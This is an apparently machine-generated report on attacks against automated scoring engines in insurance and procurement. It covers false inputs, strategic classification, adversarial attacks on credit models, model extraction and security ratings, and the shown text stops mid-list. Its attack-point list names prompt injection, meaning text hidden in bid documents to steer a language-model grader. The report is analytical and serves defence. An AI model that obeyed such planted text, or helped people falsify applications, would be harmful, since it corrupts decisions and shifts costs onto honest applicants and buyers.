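# Manipulation and Exposure of Automated Scoring Engines in Insurance and Procurement

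## How an automated score becomes a decision and where it can be attacked

An automated scoring engine is software that turns data about a person, company or system into a number or grade, which someone then uses in a decision. Insurers use these engines to choose whom to cover and what to charge, and companies and public bodies use them to compare suppliers. The most familiar kind is the credit-style scorecard, which adds and subtracts points for facts such as late payments. Other engines produce security ratings, which score an organisation's cyber security mainly from what a rating firm can observe from outside. Some buyers now have language models read and grade bids. A still newer product, the AI-risk rating, estimates how likely a company's AI systems are to cause a loss.

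All of these engines run on data that other people supply or can influence, and those people often have a financial stake in the result. Input manipulation means giving a scoring engine different information, without changing the real risk, to get a different score. People lied on insurance forms long before computers read them, but automation makes a successful trick easier to find and repeat. An engine applies the same rule to everyone, so a trick that works once will probably work again, and many engines can be reached through a web page where a stranger can try one answer after another.

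### From data to decision

Most engines follow the same steps. The engine extracts input fields from a data source, such as a credit file or a bid document, and a model converts the fields into a score. The operator then compares the score with a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes, for example from refusal to acceptance or from one price to another. Sometimes a person makes the final decision.

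Car insurance pricing in the United States shows how a score becomes a decision. The insurer or a vendor uses the driver's credit file to compute a credit-based insurance score, which predicts insurance claims (an ordinary credit score predicts loan repayment). The insurer may then sort customers into risk groups by score and raise or lower the premium for each group. NAIC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2026), a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, distinguishes using the score for underwriting, which determines whether a customer can get cover, from using it for rating, which determines the price. The scoring company FICO introduced these scores in the early 1990s and estimates that about 95 percent of car insurers and 85 percent of home insurers use them where state law allows. Insurers rarely rely only on the score. They also look at claims history, driving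 record and location, and most states forbid them to refuse a customer or raise a rate on the score alone.

The arithmetic inside a scoring model can be very simple. A tabular model takes a row of named fields as input, such as income, age and claims history, and a scorecard is the simplest kind. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) gives a scorecard built on consumer credit data, in which everyone starts with 385 points. A borrower with more than 95.4 percent of accounts never in arrears gains 5 points, while one at 58.4 percent or below loses 24. Borrowers using up to 26.3 percent of their available revolving credit gain 8 points, those in the next band lose 3, and those above 59.4 percent lose 13. These credit-use bands reflect real differences, since 35 percent of borrowers in the lowest band defaulted, against 59 percent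 in the middle one. But a borrower who goes from 26.4 to 26.3 percent gains 11 points, and such a small change is unlikely to affect anyone's risk much.

Choosing a supplier follows the same chain with messier sources. Between January and May 2025, the US state of Georgia tested a tool for grading bids on large technology contracts. Georgia Technology Authority's *AI-Powered Vendor Evaluation Lightens the Load in Government Procurement* (2025), the agency's own entry for an award, describes the process. Software extracts the text from the vendor's documents. A language model then finds and quotes the passage that answers each mandatory question, grades it on a six-step scale from "No Response" to "Excellent", gives reasons for the grade and attaches a confidence figure from 1 to 5. Human evaluators can change any grade before the final scores go forward, and each output is tagged with the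 version of the scoring rubric used. The agency reports that evaluation took nearly 50 percent less time and that scoring was over 90 percent consistent. High consistency does not show that the scores are correct, because a tool that gives full marks for a false claim can do so every time.

How much such a score binds the buyer varies widely. Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026) lists 37 uses of AI by governments, including supplier risk profiles that the US General Services Administration updates continuously and supplier-scoring algorithms at South Africa's National Treasury. It finds overall that AI supports procurement decisions and does not replace them. US defence rules are consistent with this. *Subpart 204.76* requires contracting officers to consider automated assessments of price risk (whether the price is in line with past prices) and supplier risk (whether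 the supplier might fail to perform or introduce supply chain risk). The companion guidance, *PGI 204.76*, describes a supplier risk score for each contractor. Officers still decide how to use the assessments, and the lack of one counts neither for nor against a bidder.

Other buyers do not allow this flexibility. In a solicitation on the tender site BidNet Direct, a college requires vendors to have a score of at least 700 from Bitsight, a firm that sells security ratings. The college will not further evaluate any offer that misses a requirement, so a supplier with a score of 695 would be excluded however good the rest of its bid.

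### Five points of attack

An attacker can reach the chain at five points.

- **The applicant's own statements.** An applicant can give a false answer, which is easiest where the engine accepts self-attestation, a statement about one's own controls that enters a score without outside verification.
- **Public data the engine collects.** A company, or somebody who wishes it ill, can change what the engine will find when it gathers signals from the internet and public records.
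- **The document a language model reads.** A bidder can place text in a proposal that steers the model reading it, a technique called prompt injection.
- **The exposed calculator.** A stranger can send queries to the calculator, the part of a scoring engine that users can reach, such as a quote form, web tool or programming interface, and learn from the answers.
- **The operator's side.** An insider, an intruder or a careless engineer can put the wrong version of the model into service or alter the score on its way out.

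An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives the wrong output. An attacker can deliver one through a form, a public record or a document. Data injection is a form of prompt injection that adds hidden content, such as skills or keywords, without giving the model any instruction. Model extraction means reconstructing a model's rule by sending it many queries and studying the answers, and the exposed calculator is the natural target for it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term black-box for attacks that need little or no knowledge of how the system works inside. It rates these the most practical attacks, since the attacker works through interfaces that exist for normal use.

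*AI for better insurance* (Bratanova, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Insurance Council of Australia, lists manipulated inputs and model extraction as current risks for automated claims handling. The report draws partly on workshops with the industry, so its list is better evidence of what insurers worry about than of how often these attacks happen.

The operator's side is the easiest to overlook because a score can go wrong there without any outsider's involvement. In the best-documented case, the credit bureau Equifax accidentally introduced a fault on 17 March 2022 when it changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Some models began to count from a fixed date instead of the current one. In a consent order, the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), attributed the fault to "test code" in a live system. The fault lasted until 8 April. By Equifax's own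 analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Thousands may have received worse credit offers as a result. The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covered Equifax's failures in handling disputes and identity theft.

Nobody had attacked Equifax, but one change on the operator's side shifted more scores in three weeks than any single applicant could by submitting false forms for a lifetime. A score that is 25 points too low looks like any other to the lender who buys it. These risks create a demand for assurance, meaning testing, audit and documentation that give outsiders grounds to rely on a scoring engine.

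### Lying, tuning and improving

Applicants can raise a score by lying, by adjusting how they present true facts, or by reducing the risk itself, so not everyone who tries to raise a score is cheating. An applicant who drives 15,000 miles a year but reports 5,000 is lying. Adjusting the presentation is subtler, because a driver who pays down a credit card the week before asking for a quote and runs the balance up again the week after has said nothing false. A company that fixes the weakness a security questionnaire asks about has reduced its risk.

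Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, a paper on testing credit scorecards, give a condition that separates manipulation from improvement. Write x for the applicant's true data, g(x) for the altered data, and f\* for the real outcome, such as whether the person will default. The alteration is adversarial only if

f\*(g(x)) = f\*(x)

Under this condition, the model's answer can change but the true outcome stays the same. Lying and tuning both meet the condition, but real improvement does not, because it also changes the outcome.

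The condition is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe f\* on the day of the application. The Illinois Department of Insurance advises residents to raise their insurance scores by paying bills on time and keeping card balances as low as possible. This is sound advice, and someone who changes their habits for good improves their finances, but following it for only a month is tuning, and the engine may receive the same number in both cases. Paying off a card also makes a person a better borrower, but not obviously a better driver. The score works because careful finances and few claims tend to go together across many customers, so a customer who changes only their finances may weaken that link without any intent to deceive. NAIC also notes critics' objection that illness or job loss can damage a person's credit without making a claim more likely.

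The same explanation that helps an honest applicant improve a score can show a dishonest one which answers to falsify. Hashemi and Fathi give the example of telling an applicant that a score of 700 would have been 780 with an income of $85,000 and five years of credit history. Strategic classification, the theory of classifiers whose subjects know the rule and change their features in response, developed around this problem.

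### A leak of data and a changed outcome

NIST distinguishes privacy compromises, such as the data thefts that dominate news about attacks on insurers and public agencies, from integrity violations, such as the manipulation of scores. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the model or the people in the data. For example, an intruder who copies an insurer's quote records exposes thousands of customers' information without changing any premiums. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants. An applicant who understates their mileage causes the insurer to calculate the wrong premium, even though no data leaks.

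The defences differ as well. Georgia lists three security features for its bid-grading tool: encryption, access control, and the removal of vendor names to prevent bias. These are sensible, but none of them checks whether a vendor's answers are true. An applicant can enter a false answer in the proper form, using a valid login, without breaching the system. Human evaluators have to check the truth of what vendors write.

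However, one kind of attack can lead to the other. NIST classes model extraction as a privacy compromise because it reveals information about the model. An attacker with a working copy of the rule can then search, unseen by the operator, for the easiest change that moves a score across the cut-off. NIST's taxonomy lists prompt injection through a document under both kinds of attack, since an attacker may use the hidden text to get a better grade or to obtain confidential data the model can access.

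### What one false field costs

Scorecards usually express risk as odds, the number of good outcomes for each bad one. At odds of 20 to 1, twenty customers have no loss for every one who does. Hashemi and Fathi give a typical conversion from odds to points:

score = 600 + (15 / ln 2) × ln(odds / 20)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At odds of 20 to 1 the last term is zero and the score is 600. Each doubling of the odds adds 15 points, so 40 to 1 gives 615 and 80 to 1 gives 630. The constants are a matter of choice. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes standard software in which the analyst sets the "points to double the odds" and a starting score. The formula uses a logarithm because it turns multiplication into addition, so a fact that multiplies the odds by a given factor is always worth the same number of points, and a clerk could add up the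 card by hand.

The figures in this example are invented. An insurer covers a single possible loss of $50,000, accepts applicants who score 620 or more, and bases each price on the estimated odds. The example leaves out expenses and profit. One applicant's true odds are 30 to 1, but a false entry in one field raises the estimate to 54 to 1.

| | True answers | One false field |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated odds, good to bad | 30 to 1 | 54 to 1 |
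| Score | about 609 | about 621 |
| Decision at a cut-off of 620 | refuse | accept |
| Estimated chance of the loss | 1 in 31 | 1 in 55 |
| Expected cost | about $1,613 | about $909 |

The real chance of the loss is still 1 in 31, so the insurer has accepted a customer it meant to refuse. The price is based on an expected cost of $909 when the true figure is $1,613, which leaves the policy underpriced by about $704.

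The damage depends heavily on the applicant's true score. A score of 620 corresponds to odds of about 50 to 1, so a somewhat smaller lie would also have worked. An applicant with a true score of 600 could tell the same lie, gain the same 13 points or so, and still be refused. Manipulation therefore benefits applicants most when they are just below a cut-off. The $704 also gives a rough idea of what the false field is worth to the applicant, and so of how much effort they might make. Researchers model this as an attack budget, which is the most money or effort they assume an applicant will put into changing inputs.

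The insurer is the first to lose money when customers distort their data. Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023) explain in *Adversarial AI in Insurance* that distorted data puts a customer in too low a risk class, so the insurer charges too little and sets aside too little for claims. If many customers do this, the insurer misjudges the quality of its whole book of policies and the capital it needs to hold. The argument is based on how insurance works, not on measured losses, but its steps are hard to dispute.

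Honest applicants may then face higher premiums. If ten customers in a pool of a hundred each cost the insurer $704, as in the example, the shortfall is about $7,040. Spreading it evenly would raise everyone's premium by about $70. Insurers defend credit-based scores by arguing that without them low-risk customers would subsidise high-risk ones, and manipulation brings back a subsidy of that kind. Bratanova and colleagues expect that less fraud could lower premiums. How much of the saving would reach customers depends on competition between insurers.

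In procurement, an inflated score can harm both the losing bidder and the buyer. A contract usually has one winner, so the bidder who should have won can lose all of it. That bidder can protest the award, and the National Law Review reports a case in which the US Government Accountability Office upheld a protest because a defence agency had skipped the price risk analysis that the rules require. A manipulated score would be much harder for a losing bidder to prove than a missing analysis, since the evidence is in the winner's documents and the buyer's software. The buyer gets a weaker supplier than the score suggested, and may not find out until the work goes wrong.

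## Applicants who adjust their data to a statistical model, 2016 to 2026

A scoring model is trained on data from people who had no reason to tailor it to the model. Once the model helps decide who gets a loan or an insurance policy, applicants have a reason to do so, and patterns that held in the old data can stop holding. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure is no longer good once it becomes a target. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game with two players and exact payoffs. The paper appeared at a conference in 2016 and gave the field its name.

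The opening example comes from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to select pupils. Parents who hear about this can fill the attic with cheap books that nobody reads, which raises the count but leaves the child no better prepared.

### The applicant's best response

In the game, a player called Jury (here the insurer or lender) publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. The other player is the applicant, who knows the rule and has true features x. The applicant can present features x′ instead, at a cost of c(x, x′), and chooses the x′ that gives the highest value of

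f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Moving from refusal to acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so a refused applicant changes the data only if switching to some acceptable x′ costs less than 2. An applicant whom the rule already accepts does not change the data. The value of acceptance therefore determines the attack budget, and no separate assumption is needed.

Jury moves first and needs a rule that still sorts people correctly after they have responded to it. The difficulty of finding one depends on what it costs people to change their data. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is the cost of the new position minus the worth of the old one. The books example fits this pattern, since a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays only for the extra books. With such costs, the method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy.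 For costs in general, they prove that no efficient method can get near the best rule unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to locally best rules, which no small adjustment improves. No efficient method finds those either, unless P equals PLS, a class of local search problems. An insurer with dozens of interlinked fields therefore can't count on computing the best rule and will have to settle for a decent one.

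A reasonably good rule may still be useful. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much each change to a review would hurt the spammer. For example, removing a malicious link defeats the purpose of the message. Their rule outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimates were quite inaccurate.

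### Why the cut-off rises and who pays

The insurer in the earlier example uses a single score with a cut-off of 620. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that acceptance is worth $700 to an applicant and that each extra point costs $50 to obtain, without changing the real risk. It is then worth paying for up to 14 points, so the cut-off lets in everyone with a true score of 606 or more. An insurer that foresees this raises the cut-off to 634, so that only people with a true score of at least 620 get in.

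| True score | Cut-off at 620 | Cut-off at 634 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | refuse (20 points would cost $1,000) | refuse |
| 609 | accept, after the applicant spends $550 | refuse (25 points would cost $1,250) |
| 625 | accept, at no cost to the applicant | accept, after the applicant spends $450 |
| 640 | accept, at no cost to the applicant | accept, at no cost to the applicant |

The higher cut-off corrects the insurer's decisions, but an applicant with a true score of 625, who was always good enough for the policy, now has to spend $450 to look like someone with 634. An applicant with the same true score who refuses to adjust their data, or doesn't know that people do this, doesn't get the policy.

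*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average minimum cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to bear to get it. Its main theorem assumes that looking safer always costs something, that looking much safer costs more, and that looking worse costs nothing. Under these conditions, an institution that faces strategic applicants is most accurate with a cut-off at least as high as the ordinary one, meaning the cut-off that would be best if applicants did not adjust their data. Any cut-off that improves on the ordinary one's accuracy also increases the social burden.

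They don't conclude that institutions should ignore manipulation. Any cut-off between the ordinary one and the most accurate one is a defensible compromise, and they think neither extreme is likely to be right in practice. One of their arguments is that applicants learn the rule over time, as self-published romance authors did when they swapped tips about Amazon's recommendation system in private chat groups. An institution could therefore raise its cut-off gradually.

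The burden can also fall more heavily on some groups, because their deserving members start with lower scores or because each point costs them more. If two groups have identical scores but every change costs the second group κ times as much, the difference in burden is κ − 1 times the first group's burden. This difference grows as the institution raises the cut-off.

Milli and colleagues looked for the other cause, lower starting scores, in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. When the researchers assumed a fixed cost per point, the gap in burden widened as the cut-off rose, whatever cost they chose. The difference in scores comes from real data, but nobody measured what a point costs a borrower, so the researchers couldn't express the burden in dollars.

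### Secret rules and published ones

One response to gaming is to hide the scoring rule. A borrower who doesn't know that points depend on using less than a certain share of available credit can't deliberately stay below it. Hardt and colleagues note that institutions often cite gaming, a major concern in credit scoring, as their reason for secrecy. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, use the term "industry approach" for keeping the rule secret and retraining the model from time to time as behaviour shifts.

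Disclosing a scoring formula can do damage. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who could join a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. The paper also cites research in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report ownership by 16 percent in a follow-up survey to look poorer.

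Hardt and colleagues nevertheless call secrecy "not a robust solution". Details leak, and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, a technique known as model extraction. European data protection rules may also require openness, since they entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. But Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may work well only if they are kept secret.

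Retraining can be slow and unstable. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a model with three behaviours, the most informative of which was also the easiest to fake. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27 before anyone reacted and 3,961 afterwards. Retraining once on the manipulated data reduced the error to 626. After about a thousand rounds of announcing a rule and learning from the response, the error was 1.96. A rule that allowed for manipulation from the start had an error of 1.94. When the simulated company used only the latest round of data, it kept alternating between two kinds of rule. The researchers chose the numbers to show how badly standard methods can fail, so manipulation would probably increase an ordinary scorecard's error much less, but anyone who retrains on last year's applicants could plausibly see the same alternation.

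The case for disclosing a scoring rule is strongest when the rule depends on things that reduce risk. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) imagine a car insurer whose model uses a car's colour and its number of safety features. Applicants can learn how each affects the price by requesting quotes online. An applicant who installs more safety features lowers both the price and the chance of a claim, so the insurer has no reason to object. An applicant who picks a different colour may lower only the price. If the insurer drops colour and keeps only causes of claims, applicants can no longer lower the price without also lowering the risk.

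Many good predictors aren't causes, so an insurer that limited itself to causes would probably give up much of what makes credit-based insurance scores useful.

Kühne and colleagues relax the restriction by letting an insurer also use fields that are consequences of the outcome, as long as applicants can't alter them directly or indirectly. They prove that, for two common kinds of applicant objective, the larger set of fields never does worse than the causes alone. The insurer needs to know which fields cause which, or to have data from several settings that help it find out.

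Björkegren and colleagues object to sorting fields into safe and unsafe, because this treats manipulation as either impossible or effortless, when most behaviour can be manipulated with some effort. They would keep the doubtful fields and give less weight to those that are easy to fake. They also point out that manipulation doesn't always make predictions worse. If all applicants are equally good at it, their scores shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same, although they have wasted some effort. If the applicants an institution wants are also the best at manipulating, the predictions can even improve. Predictions get worse when the ability to manipulate varies for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

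### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren and colleagues then worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi to test their method, recruiting 1,557 adults with smartphones. Participants kept an app on their phones for about 16 weeks that recorded how they used them, though not the content of calls or messages. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 measures from the data.

The app imitated the "digital credit" services that set loan limits from phone data. At the time, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they instead paid people for appearing to be a certain type of person.

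The first weeks of the experiment had no incentives and showed how people normally behaved. In later weeks the app offered randomly chosen participants money for changing one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings. The researchers had also asked focus groups for the easiest ways to change each measure and discussed these with every participant at enrolment, to imitate a world in which these tricks had already spread.

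People responded more strongly to rewards for behavior that was easy to change. Each cent of reward per text produced about 24.5 extra texts, while each cent of reward per person called during working hours produced only about 0.5 extra people called. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to manipulate than complicated measures such as the variation in call length. Manipulation was also 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability as for someone at the 10th.

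These measurements feed into a short formula. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, and a change of size d costs the person ½ × C × d², the best change is

d = β / C

For example, at a payment of 6 shillings per text and a C of 2, the best response is to send 3 extra texts, which earn 18 shillings and take effort worth 9 shillings. An ordinary regression uses the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour, while the strategy-robust version uses those that fit best after everyone has made this adjustment. The strategy-robust version therefore fits the original data slightly worse and puts less weight on texts.

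In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10 at the time) if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the rule. Disclosing it reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23 percent on average, and that of the strategy-robust models by about 8 percent. The researchers conclude from this that moving from a secret rule to a public one would reduce predictive performance by less than 8 percent in their setting. These figures come from the April 2020 version of the paper, which has since been revised as *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

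The result is good evidence that a designer who measures how hard it is to manipulate the data can disclose more, but weaker evidence about how much a lender or insurer would lose. Phone data explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income and in intelligence scores, so there was little accuracy to lose on those targets. The stakes were also small. Someone seeking a large loan has more reason to persist than someone who might earn $10 in a week, and may have months to find an easier way to manipulate the data.

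### Why methods for images fail on tables

Computer scientists came to the same problem through research on adversarial examples, which developed around images. In this work, an attacker changes many pixels by tiny amounts. Researchers usually limit the mathematical distance between the original and altered images, as a proxy for whether a person would notice the change.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, explain why the idea of an unnoticeable change, which comes from work on images, doesn't work for tabular models. Every pixel holds the same kind of value, but the fields of an application may hold a salary, an age and a marital status. In their example, a fraud detector sees the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It is hard to say whether anyone would notice a change from $200 to $201, and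 the question makes even less sense for a change from an Android phone to an iPhone. A fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector instead of $200 won't care that the change was large, only what it cost and what it brought in.

The standard attacks on image models are also hard to apply to applicants' data. They follow the model's gradient, which shows how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Marital status can't change by a tiny amount, and an attack that ignores this may produce an impossible value. Some fields can't be negative, and others depend on each other, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Scoring models built from decision trees don't have a usable gradient.

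Early work kept much of the approach used on images. Kireev and colleagues describe LowProFool, an attack that Ballet and colleagues published in 2019, as making larger changes to fields that have little to do with the outcome, on the assumption that a human reviewer would pay less attention to them. But the attack doesn't ensure that the altered application is possible. In 2020 Ghamizi and colleagues used search instead of gradients to test credit-scoring systems whose inputs have to obey constraints.

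Kireev and colleagues also use search, and they assign a dollar cost to each change. Their simulated attacker starts from a real application, can query the model, and changes one field at a time, choosing the change that moves the score furthest per dollar. The attacker goes ahead if the gain exceeds the total cost by a chosen margin. On a set of about 600,000 card payments, this method succeeded more often and at lower cost than a gradient attack adapted from image research. Successful attacks made an average profit of $10 to $125, depending on the model.

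The test closest to insurance and credit decisions used data on 300,000 applicants for home loans. The researchers assumed that an applicant could change 28 of the 33 fields. They priced changing an email address or the hour of the application at $0.10, a phone number at $10, a temporary transfer of a car to another owner at $100 and a forged diploma at $1,000. Each extra dollar of apparent income cost a dollar. The average profit per successful attack was between $400,000 and $600,000, but this counts the whole loan as profit. The figure therefore applies to a fraudster who never intends to repay, and greatly overstates how much an ordinary borrower would gain by lying.

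Removing every field that applicants can alter can make a model much less accurate. In the same data, a home loan model with all the fields was right 68.0 percent of the time, and one without the alterable fields was right 55.6 percent of the time, not far above the 50.1 percent of random guessing. For detecting automated Twitter accounts, removing the alterable fields made almost no difference (77.5 against 77.3 percent). Whether it is practical to use only fields that nobody can manipulate therefore depends on the application, and for home loans it seems not to be.

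The alternative is adversarial training, in which the developer adds manipulated examples with the correct outcomes to the training data. Kireev and colleagues found that it worked when the developer estimated the attacker's budget correctly, but that the attacker still made a large profit when the developer greatly underestimated it.

For home loans, training a model on the assumption that all applicants had the same budget for manipulating their data gave little protection against attackers who spent more when the loan was bigger. With some settings, it increased their profit. Training that protected larger loans more heavily did better, and one version cut the attackers' success rate by 40 percent without reducing accuracy. But the developer has to estimate the attackers' aims, costs and gains, which is difficult without knowing who they are.

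### Credit piggybacking

Some of the home-loan fields were scores from outside credit agencies, which an applicant can't simply type in. Kireev and colleagues based their price for changing these on credit piggybacking, in which a person with a good credit record agrees to share a credit account for a fee. Their stylised model puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that the donor has a perfect score. After one round the buyer's score becomes the average of the two:

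x′ = (x + 1) / 2

A buyer who starts at 0.4 reaches 0.7 after one round and 0.85 after a second. Each round halves the distance to a perfect score, so the gains shrink from 0.3 to 0.15 and then to 0.075. The number of rounds needed to get from x to x′ is

n = log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

and the total cost is n times the price of a round, which the researchers set at $10,000 for the sake of example. By this formula, going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

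When each point has a fixed price, as in the insurance example above, the people who benefit are mainly those just below a cut-off. Piggybacking could help people much further down. If buyers can only purchase whole rounds and the cut-off is 0.7, an applicant at 0.4 and an applicant at 0.69 both need one round. A lender that watches only for suspicious scores near the cut-off would miss the applicant at 0.4.

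The researchers say that the model isn't fully realistic, because they can't know exactly how credit agencies calculate their scores. Agencies may give a shared account much less weight than a simple average does. The practice is real, but the $10,000 price and the averaging rule are best read as an illustration that the cost of a better score doesn't have to rise linearly.

### Training against one attack and facing another

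In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested how well adversarial training works when the real attack differs from the one in the training data. They started from 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. They trained three families of model to predict which borrowers would repay: a logistic regression (the method behind many traditional scorecards), an ordinary neural network, and a transformer adapted to tables.

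The researchers allowed changes only to fields that a borrower could plausibly influence. These were annual income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance on revolving credit, the share of revolving credit in use, the purpose of the loan and the ZIP code. They used four attacks:

- **FGSM** takes a single step in the direction that makes the model more confident of repayment.
- **PGD** does the same in 40 smaller steps.
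- **DeepFool** looks for the smallest change that crosses the line between predicted default and predicted repayment.
- **Salt-and-pepper noise** pushes some fields to their highest or lowest values and swaps categories at random, without using any knowledge of the model.

The FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks changed only the four numerical fields and were designed to make the model classify future defaulters as people who would repay. They require full access to the model, which an outsider would rarely have without first reconstructing it. FGSM and PGD could move a field by up to a tenth of its range. A borrower could lower the share of credit in use by that much, roughly ten percentage points, by paying down a card for a month.

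Models without any defence held up moderately well. The study's main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random repaid loan as safer than a random defaulted one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It fell from about 0.90 to between 0.855 and 0.878, depending on the model and the attack. These attacks could change only fields under the borrower's control. In a preliminary test that let the attacks change any field, FGSM and PGD of the same strength lowered the AUC much further, to 0.78 and 0.74 respectively. Tests that ignore what an applicant can change will therefore exaggerate the danger.

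A lender may care more about the share of future defaulters that the model catches, and this fell further.

| Undefended model | Original data | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
| Neural network | 77.3% | 69.8% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| Transformer | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |

Under DeepFool, the transformer missed about half of the defaulters. In a test set of roughly 62,600 loans, it passed about 3,100 more bad loans as good than it did on the original data. The noise did less harm to the detection of defaulters, and it made all three models predict more defaults overall. That would not help an applicant get a loan, so the noise imitates faulty data better than it imitates fraud.

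The researchers then trained each model in six ways: on the original data, with examples of one of the four attacks, and with a mixture of attacks. The attacked examples made up 20 percent of the training data in each defended version. They tested every version on the original data and on all four attacks. These are the AUC figures for the transformer, for which FGSM and PGD gave the same results in testing:

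| Training data | Original test | FGSM or PGD test | DeepFool test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Robustness was strongest when the test attack resembled the training attack. FGSM and PGD are similar, and training on either protected against both but not against noise. Training on noise didn't protect against FGSM or PGD, and the wrong defence could make a model less robust. Under DeepFool, the transformer trained on noise caught only 46.7 percent of defaulters, fewer than the model without any defence.

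The other two model families showed much the same pattern, with smaller gains. When training and test both used FGSM or PGD, the logistic regression reached an AUC of about 0.95 and the neural network reached between 0.952 and 0.959. With mixed training, the neural network's AUC was 0.91 or slightly higher on those attacks, 0.898 on DeepFool and 0.867 on noise. The researchers recommend mixed training for the neural network and the transformer when nobody knows what an attacker will do.

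Some of these figures look too good. With matched training, the transformer separated good loans from bad ones better after the attack (0.980) than on honest data (0.905), though an attack shouldn't make this easier. The researchers explain that FGSM and PGD shift the fields by a fixed amount and that the model learns to recognise the shift, so the manipulation in effect identifies defaulters.

Real applicants are unlikely to be so easy to tell apart. Many people who would repay also pay down a card before they apply, and liars don't all lie by the same amount. The improvement under DeepFool, from 0.856 to 0.907, is probably a better guide to what adversarial training can do, because DeepFool makes only the smallest change that alters the model's decision and leaves a less regular trace. The researchers also consider that improvement more genuine.

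The claim that robustness does not worsen performance on honest data also needs some qualification. The transformer trained on FGSM was 84.6 percent accurate on the original data, compared with 82.4 percent for the undefended one. But it achieved this by predicting fewer defaults, and the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9 to 68.4 percent. A lender loses more on a default than on turning away a good borrower, so it might well prefer the undefended model, or move the cut-off to compensate.

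Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the whole test on loans from Prosper, another lending platform. All the models predicted repayment less accurately there, but each defence worked against the same attacks as before. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks are stylised and leave out much of what shapes real fraud, including lenders' checks on what borrowers tell them.

### What carries over to insurance prices

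All these measurements come from lending, payments, social media accounts and phone use. There is much less evidence on insurance pricing models. The car insurer with the safety features and the colours is hypothetical, and Kühne and colleagues cite one measured effect, from research by Lee and colleagues on usage-based car insurance. Insurers that sell this product monitor a customer's driving for a limited period and use the data to set the price. Drivers behaved differently while insurers monitored them, which made the predictions less accurate. This tuning led insurers to price a few weeks of unusual driving as though it were habitual.

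The lending results should carry over in part, because insurers use the same kinds of tabular model and often the same credit files. But a fraudster who keeps an entire home loan can afford $10,000 for a better credit score, while the false field in the earlier insurance example was worth about $704, so piggybacking at that price would lose money. An applicant for car insurance is more likely to change something that costs nothing, such as the annual mileage they report. The exception is a customer who has already paid for a better credit record to get a mortgage and can use it with an insurer at no extra cost.

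Price bands also give more people a reason to adjust their data. When a lender uses a single cut-off, mostly the applicants near it have that reason. An insurer that sorts customers into ten bands by score has nine cut-offs, so far more of its customers will be within a few points of a better price, even if each has less to gain.

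## Ratings and predictions built from public signals, 2017 to 2026

Security rating firms such as Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and Black Kite score a company by examining it over the internet and buying more data from others, usually without asking it to fill in a form. They sell the scores to the company's customers and insurers. A company therefore has less opportunity to lie than a loan applicant, who can misstate their income on a form. But the firms see only outward signs of security. Some of those signs are wrong, and a company can change others without becoming safer.

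### How a rater scores a company from outside

Raters keep their formulas secret, but the American Bankers Association's *Security Ratings* (2019), a guide for banks, describes a process they largely share.

1. The rater works out which internet addresses belong to the company. These are the numbers that identify machines connected to the internet.
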